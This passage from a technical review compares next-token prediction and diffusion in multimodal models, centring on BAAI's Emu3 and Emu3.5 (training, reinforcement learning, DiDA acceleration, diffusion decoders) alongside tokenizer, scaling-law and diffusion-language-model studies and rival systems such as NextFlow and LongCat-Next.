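| Flow matching for text and images | 0.71 | 69.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 |
| Next-token text, diffusion images (Transfusion style) | 0.67 | 68.5 | 33.7 | 31.3 |
| Next-token text and images (Chameleon style) | 0.37 | 56.4 | 38.4 | 42.4 |

The Chameleon-style model was far behind on generation, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. On understanding, it scored lower than the hybrid on VQAv2 but higher on MMBench and SEED-Bench. SEED-Bench questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and the hybrid's score of 31.3% suggests it had hardly learned to answer in that format. The comparison with the discrete design again changes both the image representation and the loss. The other two designs share a visual pathway, so the comparison between them is cleaner.

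The two methods can also be used in sequence. Mao, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Know, then Draw*, first trained a transformer to predict image tokens, then froze it and trained additional diffusion layers to generate the pixels, guided by the predicted tokens. They compared this with three diffusion-only methods. All four final generators had about 400 million parameters and trained on the same number of images.

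Autoregression followed by pixel diffusion scored 65.5% on GenEval, compared with 61.2% for pixel diffusion alone and 57.3% for diffusion on compressed images. Compressed-image diffusion followed by pixel diffusion scored 56.6%, so two-stage training alone does not explain the gain. Mao and colleagues conclude that autoregression is the better way to learn what images contain. But the two-stage methods also used different representations. The autoregressive method predicted tokens made from the features of Qwen2.5-VL, a model trained to answer questions about images, while the diffusion method used features from DINOv3, a different pretrained network. Some of the advantage could come from Qwen2.5-VL's training on language.

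The effect of adding diffusion depended on the tokenizer. When Mao and colleagues used Emu3.5's tokenizer, the first stage alone scored 57.5% on GenEval, and adding diffusion lowered the score to 54.7%. With the Qwen-based tokenizer, adding diffusion raised the score from 50.4% to 65.5%, although that tokenizer reconstructs images far less accurately.

The 57.5% is the result in Mao and colleagues' study that bears most directly on Emu3, though they don't dwell on it. A purely autoregressive model with a BAAI tokenizer achieved it, and it is about the same as the 57.3% for compressed-image diffusion. On DPG-Bench the autoregressive model scored 65.9 and the diffusion model 64.3, even though the autoregressive model had only 250 million parameters, compared with 400 million. It predicted tokens in random order and received its prompts from a separate text encoder, so it differed from Emu3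 in more than size. Still, it shows that a model can use a codebook without losing by the margins in the Chameleon comparisons.

### Better tokens for next-token prediction

If tokens matter this much, developers may be able to improve Emu3's approach without adding diffusion. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in models that use next-token prediction for everything. The researchers started from the Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, added image tokens to the vocabulary, and continued training on up to 60 million examples.

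More accurate reconstruction by the image tokenizer did not reliably improve the unified model. One change to the GigaTok tokenizer improved its reconstruction FID from 0.81 to 0.51, but the resulting model generated images no better and its VQAv2 score fell from 52.3 to 51.3. Training the UniTok tokenizer to tie its tokens to the meaning of images worsened its reconstruction FID from 1.86 to 2.23, but the VQAv2 score of the model using it rose from 57.2 to 61.3 and the model's images matched their prompts better.

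Tying tokens to meaning made individual image tokens more informative about what was in the picture. The gain was largest when the model predicted words for visible objects in captions. Tying tokens to meaning could also have helped by making sequences of image tokens more regular and so easier to predict, but measurements of short sequences showed no consistent increase in regularity.

Li and colleagues also varied the codebook from 1,024 to 8,192 and 16,384 entries. Since a larger codebook makes each token harder to predict, they divided the image loss by the number of bits per token:

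adjusted loss = loss / log₂(codebook size)

The middle codebook had the lowest adjusted loss on images, but the largest gave the best results after fine-tuning, possibly because it kept more detail. Like the plateau Fan and colleagues found, this shows that loss is a limited guide to image quality, since a model can get better at predicting its tokens without making better pictures.

The study included no diffusion models, so it can't show whether better tokens would close the gap with a hybrid. Its models also started from pretrained language models, which BAAI avoided for Emu3. The results do suggest that earlier comparisons with Chameleon's recipe may have reflected a weak tokenizer as well as the method.

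### How learning images affects text

Transfusion did better on text than the Chameleon models, even though both learn text in the same way. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues compared the perplexity of models with 0.76 billion parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The standard Llama 2 recipe, trained only on text, reached 10.1 on web text. Adding images by diffusion raised this to 10.4. On their own, Chameleon's changes to stabilize training raised it from 10.1 to 11.0, and also predicting image tokens raised it to 11.8.

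About half of the damage to text therefore came from the stability changes. Zhou and colleagues couldn't remove them because training was unstable without them. Emu3 may avoid some of this damage because BAAI stayed close to the Llama 2 design.

The other half came from predicting image tokens. Li and colleagues found a related effect, in which changing only the image tokenizer changed how well their models predicted ordinary text. The difference largely disappeared when they removed image-token prediction and used images only as inputs for captions. A plausible explanation is that image and text tokens compete for the model's capacity, though neither experiment tests this directly.

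The conflict can be very small when a model uses diffusion for images. Tong and colleagues trained hybrids from scratch, with 1.5 billion active parameters per token, on about 520 billion tokens each of text and other data. They compared these with a model trained on the same amount of text alone. Adding raw video slightly improved perplexity on web text compared with the text-only model. Adding image-caption pairs made it worse, and they suggest this is because the language of captions is unlike ordinary web text. On a second collection of text, further from the training data, all the mixtures did slightly worse than text alone.

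All of the study's models use diffusion for images, so we can't conclude from it that Emu3's method, next-token prediction, would have done worse on the same data. The study can still show that a hybrid need not sacrifice much text ability, which removes one possible argument against hybrids.

Tong and colleagues' results with a single image encoder support part of BAAI's thinking. Many hybrids use one encoder to understand images and another to generate them, but they used SigLIP 2, an encoder trained to match images with text, for both tasks. Replacing the Stable Diffusion encoder with SigLIP 2 raised the DPG-Bench score from 0.47 to 0.57 on a scale of 0 to 1. SigLIP 2 alone also beat a version with two encoders. This suggests that one representation can serve both tasks, as BAAI argues, although here the representation is continuous rather than discrete. Tong and colleagues note that such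 encoders can still lose fine detail.

### Why images and text scale differently

A developer with more compute can spend it on a larger model or on more training data. To find the best split, Tong and colleagues trained models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets C and recorded which size did best. In their hybrids, the best number of parameters N and the best number of training tokens D grew as follows:

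- Text: N ∝ C^0.47 and D ∝ C^0.53
- Images: N ∝ C^0.37 and D ∝ C^0.63

If compute rises 100-fold, the best text model becomes about 9 times larger and trains on 11 times more data, while the best image model becomes only 5.5 times larger but trains on 18 times more data. A unified model has one size for both, so the mismatch in how much data they need grows with scale. The best amount of data grows as model size to the power 0.63/0.37 for images and 0.53/0.47 for text, and these exponents differ by about 0.57. A model 100 times larger therefore needs a ratio of image data to text data that is 100^0.57, or about 14, times higher.

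Tong and colleagues reduced this mismatch with a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model have many more parameters without more computation per token. One version used only 1.5 billion of its 13.5 billion parameters for each token. In a series of matched design changes, switching to experts lowered text perplexity from 15.06 to 12.49 and raised the DPG-Bench score from 0.57 to 0.63. The data exponents moved closer together, to 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images. By the same arithmetic, a model 100 times larger would need only about 5 times more image data relative to text.

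The router assigned more experts to text than to images without being programmed to. It also sent image tokens to nearly the same experts whether the model was describing an image or generating one, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. This is some evidence that understanding and generation share components in these models, but both tasks also use the same SigLIP 2 features, which could produce much of the overlap.

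It's unclear whether images always need this much data or only need it with diffusion. Mao and colleagues fitted scaling laws for autoregressive prediction of image tokens, using models from 56 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They found exponents between 0.47 and 0.53 for both model size and data, close to the balanced growth of text models. Their tokens, data and losses differ from Tong and colleagues', so this isn't a matched comparison. If the result held up, it would be an advantage for a design like Emu3's, because image and text data could grow at similar rates in one network.

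### Whether diffusion can model language

BAAI's strongest claim, that autoregression is the only universal path, also depends on whether diffusion can model text. Huang Tiejun argues that diffusion can't capture the connections between words, but diffusion language models do exist. One family, LLaDA, restores masked tokens, and its developers have scaled it to 100 billion parameters. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites open masked diffusion models that reportedly generate text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive ones at comparable accuracy. At least one of these, Nemotron-TwoTower, builds on a pretrained autoregressive model, so its accuracy isn't due to diffusion alone.

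A weaker version of Huang's objection is that diffusion learns language inefficiently. Nie and colleagues had earlier found that a masked diffusion model needs 16 times the training compute of an autoregressive model to predict text equally well. Wang and colleagues re-examined this figure by training about 1,700 language models with up to 2.1 billion parameters, not counting the token vectors.

Part of the gap came from how researchers score diffusion models. An autoregressive model gives the exact probability of a text. For a masked diffusion model, the usual score is an upper bound on the loss:

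−log p(x) ≤ average over t of (1/t) · ∑ −log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)

Here t is the probability of masking each token, and the sum runs over the masked tokens. The bound equals the model's average loss when it reveals the tokens in random order. In practice, though, the model usually reveals the token it is most confident about first. Wang and colleagues multiplied the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens when it reveals them in that order, which gives an exact score. They then changed the models too.

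| Diffusion language model | Training compute relative to autoregression |
|---|---|
| Masks the whole text, scored with the upper bound | 17.8 times |
| The same models, scored exactly | 12.8 times |
| Restores blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 times |
| Blocks of 32, with separate layers for finished and masked text | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8, with separate layers | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4, with separate layers | 3.0 times |

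These multiples make the differences in quality seem larger than they are, because language models improve slowly with compute. In the fitted law for autoregression, the loss is proportional to C^−0.062, so doubling compute reduces it by about 4%. At a budget of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, the fitted losses correspond to a perplexity of about 10.8 for autoregression and 16.2 for diffusion over the whole text. Diffusion needs 12.8 times the compute to close this gap of about 15% in loss. Accuracy on eight standard text tests broadly followed the same ranking as the loss.

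The table can support either side. It shows that the old figure exaggerated diffusion's disadvantage, and that better designs reduce it further. But block models generate blocks from left to right and use diffusion only within each one. With a block size of 1, this would be next-token prediction. Much of the improvement therefore came from making diffusion more autoregressive, and Wang and colleagues themselves take it as evidence that some left-to-right order helps with language. This is a better argument for BAAI than the comparison with ink, although it concerns efficiency, not whether diffusion can model language at all.

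Diffusion with continuous noise, the kind that Huang's ink comparison fits best, also works for text if a model adds the noise to vectors that represent the words. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) found that the loss of such a model falls with compute at a similar rate to autoregression and discrete diffusion. The model performs worse with the same compute, and Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that continuous diffusion needs 20 times the compute of autoregression. Because the rates are similar, this disadvantage stays roughly constant over the range tested, whereas a method that couldn't learn the structure of language should fall further behind.

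Tao and colleagues' model applies continuous diffusion to both text and images. It generates text in blocks of eight tokens, each by flow matching on vectors from a pretrained text encoder. The full version has 1.6 billion parameters and scores 0.82 on GenEval and 67.2 on MMBench, compared with Emu3's 0.54 on original GenEval prompts and 58.5 on MMBench. It uses pretrained encoders and doesn't handle video, so it doesn't refute BAAI's claim about all kinds of data. It generates its blocks in order, which makes it autoregressive in the broad sense. But it has no codebook and doesn't choose each next token from a fixed vocabulary, so a model can use a single objective for text and images without using Emu3's next-token prediction.

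Diffusion may have an advantage when text is scarce. Wang and colleagues cite two studies, by Prabhudesai and colleagues and by Ni and colleagues, in which masked diffusion eventually overtook autoregression when models trained repeatedly on the same limited data. A likely reason is that masked diffusion hides different tokens on each pass, so the same sentence provides new prediction tasks, while next-token prediction repeats the same ones. This advantage matters more as developers run out of new text, but it doesn't contradict the compute gap, which Wang and colleagues measured without that shortage.

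All of these text experiments are small. Wang and colleagues' largest budget was 3 × 10²⁰ operations, where the gap almost exactly matched their fitted laws' prediction. Zhou and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models used about 2 × 10²² operations, or about 70 times as many. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) lists as an open question whether diffusion language models scale as well as autoregressive ones when data is plentiful. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026), nobody has yet trained a discrete diffusion model with the parameters, compute and data of the leading autoregressive models, and existing ones often give good answers when they generate slowly but struggle when they produce many tokens at once.

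## Emu3.5: BAAI's larger model and the diffusion parts it added

BAAI has tested next-token prediction at a far larger scale than any of these experiments did. Emu3.5, its successor to Emu3, came out in October 2025 with 34.1 billion parameters and about 13 trillion tokens of pre-training. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 30 times as many as the largest Transfusion model (7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens). BAAI trained no diffusion model on the same data, so Emu3.5 doesn't provide a controlled comparison of the two methods. But BAAI is autoregression's strongest advocate, and with Emu3.5 it added diffusion in three places.

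### What stayed and what changed

*Emu3.5* describes a model that works like Emu3 at its core, though most of the numbers are different. One transformer still learns to predict discrete tokens one at a time, with a cross-entropy loss for both text and images, and visual tokens still have half the weight of text tokens in pre-training.

| | Emu3 | Emu3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 34.1 billion |
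| Starting point | Random parameters | Qwen3, a language model |
| Pixels per token | 8×8 | 16×16 |
| Codebook | 32,768 codes | 131,072 codes |
| Tokens for a 512×512 image | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Context length | 131,072 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
| Video | Tokens for every group of four frames | Tokens for keyframes, diffusion for the frames between |

An image of 1,024 tokens at 17 bits each takes up about 2.2 kilobytes, compared with 7.7 for Emu3. BAAI states that the new tokenizer still reconstructs images better than the old one, but its published comparison covers only tokenizers with 16×16 blocks, which leaves out Emu3's. An improvement is plausible because BAAI enlarged the tokenizer to 455 million parameters and trained it to reproduce features from the image-text encoder SigLIP. The SigLIP training ties the tokens more closely to meaning, which also helped the next-token models in Li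 and colleagues' tokenizer experiments.

BAAI also started Emu3.5 from Qwen3 instead of training it from scratch. Qwen3 was itself trained by next-token prediction, so this doesn't weaken the case for autoregression, and being able to build on an existing language model is one of the method's practical advantages. But Emu3 was notable partly because its transformer worked without any pretrained parts, and Emu3.5 provides no further evidence for that result.

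Videos that BAAI turned into illustrated transcripts make up 55% of the pre-training data. BAAI collected about 63 million videos averaging 6.5 minutes each, or roughly 790 years of footage. Software cut each video into scenes, took one frame from each short scene and several from longer ones, transcribed the speech, and put the frames and text in order of time. On average, it took one frame every 3.7 seconds. The rest of the data is plain text, captioned images and video, and examples of image editing. Some of the images come from open text-to-image models. BAAI cites FLUX.1 Kontext, which uses flow matching, so Emu3.5 was trained partly on a diffusion model's output.

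Sampling frames this sparsely lets Emu3.5 cover more time with a shorter context. At 1,024 tokens each, 32 frames fill the context and, at the average rate, span about two minutes, though any text reduces the room for frames. Emu3 needed nearly four times as many tokens for five seconds. But Emu3.5's transformer is trained on a series of stills rather than continuous motion.

### Reinforcement learning on every task at once

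After pre-training, BAAI split Emu3 into one network for generation and another for understanding, but it fine-tuned Emu3.5 on all its tasks together. The fine-tuning used 150 billion tokens of data covering text, questions about images, image generation, image editing, illustrated stories and instructions, and sequences for exploration and robotics.

It then used reinforcement learning on these tasks jointly. For each prompt, the model produces eight outputs, and a set of automatic judges scores them. Some judges apply to every task, such as those for visual appeal and match to the prompt. Others are specific, such as a text-recognition program for images with writing and a face-recognition program for edited portraits. BAAI converts each score to a scale of 1 to 10 and combines them into a reward r. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each output with the others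 for the same prompt:

advantage of output i = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

If four outputs get a reward of 5 and four get 7, the mean is 6, the standard deviation is 1, and the advantages are −1 and +1. These advantages replace the reward minus the average reward in the basic update. The update again works the same way for words and image codes. During training, the average reward rose from about 4.5 to over 7.1. This shows that the method runs stably at this scale, but it isn't independent evidence of better images, because the model was optimising these scores.

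BAAI eventually made a separate model for generating and editing single images by adding a stage of reinforcement learning, and most of its published scores come from that model. The model card for *Emu3.5* lists two sets of weights, Emu3.5-Image for single pictures and the general Emu3.5 for sequences of text and pictures. BAAI's experiments didn't include a standard test of image understanding such as MMMU, so they don't show whether understanding improved along with generation.

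### Image results

Emu3.5's images follow prompts far better than Emu3's. The score rose from 0.66 to 0.86 on GenEval and from 80.60 to 88.26 on DPG-Bench. BAAI also compared Emu3.5 with the leading systems of October 2025. OneIG-Bench, the broadest of these tests, has English and Chinese versions and averages separate scores for prompt match, text accuracy, reasoning, style and diversity. LongText-Bench and CVTG-2K test only whether the text in an image is correct.

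| Test | Emu3.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT-Image-1 | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneIG-Bench, English, overall | 0.564 | 0.550 | 0.533 | 0.539 |
| – writing | 0.994 | 0.894 | 0.857 | 0.891 |
| – diversity | 0.151 | 0.182 | 0.151 | 0.197 |
| LongText-Bench, English | 0.976 | 0.869 | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| LongText-Bench, Chinese | 0.928 | 0.326 | 0.619 | 0.946 |
| CVTG-2K, words correct | 0.912 | 0.736 | 0.857 | 0.829 |

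On the Chinese version of OneIG-Bench, Emu3.5 came second with 0.529, behind Qwen-Image with 0.548 and almost level with ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 at 0.528.

Emu3.5's lead on the English version comes entirely from its writing score. The other four scores average 0.456 for Emu3.5 and 0.464 for Gemini. Emu3.5 also ranked first in image editing, but by small margins. It scored 4.41 on ImgEdit and 7.59 on GEdit-Bench, while versions of Qwen-Image came second with 4.35 and 7.56.

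Emu3.5's success at rendering text is surprising, because codebooks lose the most detail in small text. Letter size may be part of the explanation. TokBench measures text in existing images, much of it tiny, while a generated poster usually has large letters, and Emu3.5 has 4,096 tokens to draw them with at 1,024×1,024 pixels. The language model it started from may also help with spelling. During reinforcement learning, BAAI also rewarded the model for text that a program could read, which is close to what these benchmarks measure. Developers of diffusion models could use the same reward, so the lead in rendering text isn't necessarily an advantage of autoregression.

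Emu3.5's weak point is diversity, where it ties with GPT-Image-1 for the lowest score of the 15 models in BAAI's English table. Reinforcement learning is a likely cause, since it concentrates probability on the kinds of image that the judges prefer, much as preference optimisation may have made Emu3's images more alike. BAAI gives no diversity score from before reinforcement learning, so this explanation is a guess.

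Emu3.5 can also alternate between text and pictures, a task that suits a model that generates everything as one sequence. BAAI had ChatGPT compare the results with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. ChatGPT preferred Emu3.5's illustrated stories in 49.2% of cases and Gemini's in 40.5%. For step-by-step visual instructions, it preferred Emu3.5's in 51.5% of cases and Gemini's in 39.0%. Emu3.5 won by wider margins on exploration and robot sequences. BAAI concedes that these abilities still lack systematic benchmarks and human evaluation.

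The image results give BAAI's modest claim much stronger support. They show that a model that predicts codebook tokens can match leading image generators, including Qwen-Image, which uses diffusion, and that Emu3's approach could do better than its middling scores. But Emu3.5 has four times as many parameters as Emu3, far more training data, a pretrained starting point and reinforcement learning, so its results can't show how well diffusion would have done with the same advantages.

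### Discrete Diffusion Adaptation

A 1,024×1,024 image takes 4,096 tokens, and Emu3.5 needs 512 seconds to generate them one by one in BAAI's baseline setup. To speed this up, BAAI developed Discrete Diffusion Adaptation (DiDA), which teaches the trained model to generate all of an image's tokens in parallel.

The adaptation comes last, after reinforcement learning. BAAI trains the model on a few billion tokens, some from its fine-tuning data and some generated by the autoregressive model itself. Each image appears twice in a training sequence, once intact and once as a noisy copy with corrupted tokens. The model learns to recover the whole image's correct tokens from the noisy copy.

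The attention mask keeps the two copies apart:

- A text token or a clean image token can use only the text and clean image tokens before it, as in ordinary next-token prediction.
- A noisy token can use the text and clean images that come before its own image, and every other noisy token of the same image, whether earlier or later.

In the snow scene, the caption is "night sky over snow" and the correct tokens are 0, 0, 1, 1. If the noisy copy reads 0, 3, 1, 2, the model can correct the 3 using the caption and all four noisy tokens, including the light patch below. An ordinary autoregressive model would have only the caption and the first 0. While the model corrects the noisy copy, it must not have access to the correct one, since it could then just copy the answer. But when it predicts a sentence or a second picture later in the sequence, it uses the correct copy and not the noisy one,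 because during generation that sentence or picture will follow a finished image.

To generate a document, the model writes text token by token as before. When it reaches an image, the program fills in the whole grid of tokens at once, and the model refines the grid over several denoising steps before returning to text. Transfusion alternates between text and images in a similar way, but it represents images as continuous vectors instead of codebook tokens.

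| Generation method | Plain setup | Optimised setup | GenEval | DPG-Bench | GEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 512 s | 120 s | 0.86 | 88.26 | 7.59 |
| DiDA | 22 s | 10 s | 0.86 | 87.46 | 7.56 |

BAAI advertises a speed-up of about 20 times. That is close to the 23-fold gain in the plain setup, but the gain is 12-fold in BAAI's optimised software, which speeds up token-by-token generation more than diffusion. These figures compare waiting times for a single image, and batching would probably narrow the gap in cost.

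Quality drops only slightly, by 0.8 points on DPG-Bench and almost nothing on the other two tests. However, none of the three focuses on rendering text in images, where Emu3.5 has its clearest lead and where a single wrong token can spoil a letter. Other researchers can't easily test this without the DiDA weights. In August 2026, the model card described the released weights as pure next-token predictors that may take several minutes per image, with a note to "stay tuned" for the DiDA version.

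### Speeding up Emu3.5 without diffusion

Two other groups have since accelerated the released Emu3.5-Image without diffusion. In *FlashAR*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) object that DiDA changes what the model was trained to do. They keep the existing output layer, which predicts the token to the right, and add a branch that predicts the token below. A small learned component sets the weight of each prediction. The model can then generate a whole diagonal of image tokens in one call, so a 32×32 grid takes 63 calls instead of 1,024.

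*ScanAR* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler scheme that needs no extra parameters. The model generates the top row token by token, then generates each later row in a single call, predicting every token from the position directly above it. This takes 64 calls, including one to process the finished top row. The paper compares the methods at 512×512 pixels.

| Version of Emu3.5-Image | Seconds per image | GenEval (out of 100) |
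|---|---|---|
| Original, token by token | 64.60 | 80.48 |
| Fine-tuned on the new data, token by token | – | 82.01 |
| Block diffusion | 6.17 | 73.83 |
| FlashAR (diagonals) | 5.68 | 80.29 |
| ScanAR (rows) | 4.69 | 82.36 |

In the control (second row), fine-tuning alone raised the score from 80.48 to 82.01, so ScanAR's apparent improvement over the original comes mostly from the new data. ScanAR itself gave a 13.8-fold speed-up with no measurable loss on the overall score.

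The poor result for block diffusion is weak evidence about DiDA because it comes from a reproduction that Zhou and colleagues trained on 80 million tokens, while BAAI used a few billion. The result may show that a model needs more retraining to switch to diffusion than to rows or diagonals, which would make sense because those methods stay closer to the model's original task.

With these shortcuts, tokens in the same row or diagonal can clash, like the red and blue patches in next-scale prediction. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect fine detail along a row. A line of writing is one example, which GenEval doesn't test. On GenEval prompts with two objects, ScanAR scored 87.9, compared with 92.2 for the fine-tuned token-by-token model, though ScanAR did better at counting and position.

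Still, the results show that a model can be autoregressive, at least in the broad sense, and become about as fast as Emu3.5 without diffusion. This weakens one argument critics could draw from BAAI's use of DiDA to speed up Emu3.5, namely that autoregressive models need diffusion to be fast.

### Diffusion decoders for images and video

BAAI's other two uses of diffusion come after the transformer has finished. One is an optional image decoder that receives the same tokens as the ordinary decoder but produces an image with twice the resolution in each direction. BAAI built it from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained it with flow matching, and then used distillation to cut the denoising steps from 50 to 4.

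BAAI compared the two decoders by turning images into tokens and back at 512×512 pixels. On TokBench, a text-recognition program correctly recognized 41.5% of words after the ordinary decoder and 51.1% after the diffusion decoder. For small text, accuracy rose from 13.0% to 18.6%. Both decoders received the same tokens, so the whole gain comes from the diffusion decoder's better guesses about what they represent. Those guesses can also depart from the original image. Reconstruction FID, which compares the reconstructed images with the originals, worsened slightly from 0.42 to 0.49, and a measure of perceived difference rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Both decoders reconstructed faces about equally well.

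Emu3's transformer generated tokens for every part of a clip, but Emu3.5's generates only keyframes, and the video decoder, a diffusion model, produces the frames between them. BAAI built the decoder from Wan2.2, an open video generator with 5 billion parameters. It receives the keyframes' tokens, a mask that marks which frames they belong to, and optionally text describing what happens between keyframes.

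For a five-second clip at 24 frames a second and 512×512 pixels, with a keyframe at each end, the transformer generates 2,048 tokens, a sixtieth of the 122,880 that Emu3 needed. But it determines only two of the 120 frames. The diffusion model generates the motion between them, such as a cup falling or a person turning, using what Wan2.2 had already learned about motion. BAAI published no scores for the resulting videos, so they can't be compared with Emu3's on VBench.

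### An accessory or a concession

Emu3.5 can be read as an autoregressive model with optional diffusion parts. BAAI used next-token prediction for all 13 trillion tokens of pre-training, for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, while DiDA needed only a few billion tokens, well under 0.1% of the total. Emu3.5 therefore learned nearly everything about language and images autoregressively. Users can leave out DiDA and the diffusion image decoder and still get a finished picture, as users of the public weights do. The order of training also matters, because BAAI could use the model's token probabilities for reinforcement learning before switching it to diffusion.

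On the other reading, BAAI conceded that next-token prediction was not all it needed. It turned to diffusion for speed, fine detail and smooth video, where theory suggested that Emu3's design would struggle. *Emu3.5* itself calls the combination of sequential text and parallel images "hybrid generation". It also describes the model as the first autoregressive model to rival closed diffusion models in "both inference speed and generation quality", but that speed comes from DiDA. If DiDA preserves quality, a transformer can generate images by diffusion as well as it can by next-token prediction. The advantage of autoregression would then lie in training, and BAAI hasn't tested whether training with diffusion from the start would have worked equally well.

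The view that diffusion is only an accessory is more convincing for still images than for video. BAAI's transformer makes competitive pictures without any diffusion, and FlashAR and ScanAR offer other ways to make it fast. For video, BAAI did concede ground to diffusion. Emu3 generated video directly, which BAAI cited as a strength of using a single method, but the larger model uses a diffusion model to generate most of the frames. It does this even though video has a natural order in time and should suit autoregression better than still images do. The likely reason is the amount of computation, since BAAI names predicting tens of thousands of visual tokens efficiently as one of the main problems it set out to solve. A tokenizer that produces fewer tokens could change that, and BAAI lists better compression among its plans.

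### What BAAI has released and announced since

BAAI put Emu3.5 into web and mobile apps in November 2025 and released software that made the public weights run four to five times faster. Its public statements then shifted towards world models, which predict how a physical scene will change. *China’s BAAI Sees AI Shifting From Language Models to Physical World Understanding* (zhangxinyue, 2026) reported that BAAI's January 2026 annual outlook described leading models as moving beyond language to understanding and predicting the physical world. World models and AI agents were the two main themes of BAAI's conference that June, according to Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026).

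Brainμ 1.0, one of the models BAAI presented there, extends the Emu approach to brain activity by turning recordings into tokens and using next-token prediction on them. Leiphone reports that it accepts several types of recording, including scalp-electrode recordings and magnetic resonance scans, from humans, macaques and mice, and links them to text, images and video inside a pretrained model. This kind of extension is what we would expect if the method were universal, as BAAI claims. The report shows that BAAI still uses next-token prediction, but it gives no comparison with other methods, so it doesn't establish that brain data require it.

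BAAI's main announcement was Physis-v0.1, which it calls the world's first general world foundation model (CGTN, 2026). Physis-v0.1 and RoboBrain Orca, a robot model still in development, are part of BAAI's planned move to predicting physical states. BAAI intends such models to cover depth and force as well as text and video.

To explain the move, BAAI divided existing world models into four groups and criticised each. In Leiphone's account, it said that language-centred models learn about the world only through words, and video generators such as Sora only through pixels. Models that reconstruct 3D scenes capture shape but not physical state, and models that predict compressed visual features, such as LeCun's JEPA series, don't necessarily capture physical laws. The criticism of video generators could also apply to Emu3.5, which BAAI counts as a world model, because its visual tokens also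 encode pixels. BAAI describes Physis's method as learning unified physical states, which is possible with autoregression, diffusion or both.

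## What other developers built

Since Emu3 came out, BAAI's competitors have built everything from pure codebook prediction to pure diffusion, and most of their technical reports explain the choice. These developers read the same papers as BAAI, and the larger ones can afford to try more than one method, so their designs show which methods informed developers thought were worth the money.

### Codebook tokens from coarse to fine

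ByteDance's NextFlow, from January 2026, takes an approach close to BAAI's. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 6 trillion tokens and predicts codebook tokens for text and images with one cross-entropy loss and one output layer. But *NextFlow* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes two features of BAAI's models. It argues that generating a 1,024×1,024 image token by token can take over ten minutes, and that a tokenizer trained mainly to reconstruct pixels produces codes that carry too little meaning for good image understanding.

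To save time, they build the image from coarse to fine by next-scale prediction, which takes about five seconds. To get more meaning into the tokens, they use a tokenizer with two codebooks. Each code number points to one entry for what a patch shows and another for how it looks. The tokenizer measures the patch's distance from each entry and picks the number with the smallest weighted sum. Suppose a patch shows grass. Code 5, which stands for green carpet, has a distance of 0.1 in appearance and 0.9 in meaning, while code 8 has distances of 0.3 and 0.2. With equal weights, the tokenizer picks code 8, because its distances add up to 0.5 and those of code 5 add up to 1.0. A tokenizer with a single codebook reconstructed images slightly better, by 0.5 decibels of PSNR, but a model trained on its tokens scored lower on GenEval.

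Next-scale prediction brought its own problem. The coarse grids determine the layout of the image but contain few tokens, so they hardly count in a loss that weights every token equally. When Zhang and colleagues raised the training resolution from 256 to 512 pixels, the GenEval score fell from 0.67 to 0.57 and the images became distorted. They then gave each token the weight

weight = 1 / (height × width of its grid)^0.9

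With this formula, the weight of a whole grid grows as its number of tokens to the power 0.1. A 64×64 grid has 1,024 times as many tokens as a 2×2 grid but only twice the weight. The distortions disappeared. Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, where they updated only the model's choices for the coarser grids.

The finished model scored 0.84 on GenEval with rewritten prompts. On DPG-Bench it scored 88.32, level with Qwen-Image and almost level with Emu3.5 (88.26). On PRISM-Bench, which uses GPT-4.1 to score images on seven aspects, it scored 78.8 overall, compared with 79.9 for Qwen-Image. It scored lowest on text in images, at 49.8 compared with 61.6 for Qwen-Image.

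NextFlow achieved these scores without diffusion. Zhang and colleagues also trained three optional diffusion decoders, with 1, 12 and 18 billion parameters, which take the predicted tokens and the caption and produce a sharper picture. The two larger decoders have more parameters than the model whose tokens they decode. All three improve small faces and small text, and the larger ones improve them more. Zhang and colleagues leave the decoders off by default because they can also change details that should stay fixed, which is a problem when a user wants to edit one part of a photograph. They concede, however, that the codebook loses information and that very realistic images sometimes need a diffusion decoder.

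NextFlow is less convincing as a unified model. Its developers found that 7 billion parameters were too few to do both generation and understanding well, and they minimized training on understanding late in pre-training. After separate fine-tuning on 40 million examples, the model scored 37.1 on MMMU, far below BAGEL's 55.3.

### Eight codes for each patch

LongCat-Next, which the Chinese delivery company Meituan released in March 2026, is much stronger at understanding and extends the codebook approach to sound. The model has 68.5 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token, and it writes text, speaks and makes images by predicting discrete tokens. Much like BAAI, Meituan's team argues in *LongCat-Next* (2026) that a model that treats images and sound as further languages can use the training software built for language models and needs no special connections between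 kinds of data.

The team reduced the codebook's losses by rounding several times. The tokenizer replaces a vector with the nearest entry in one codebook, then rounds the remaining error with a second codebook, and so on for eight levels. To illustrate two levels with single numbers instead of vectors, suppose the first codebook holds 0, 0.5 and 1, and the second holds −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The first rounds 0.37 to 0.5, leaving an error of −0.13, which the second rounds to −0.1. The stored value is 0.4, which reduces the error from 0.13 to 0.03. Together, the two codebooks have eight entries but can represent 15 different values.

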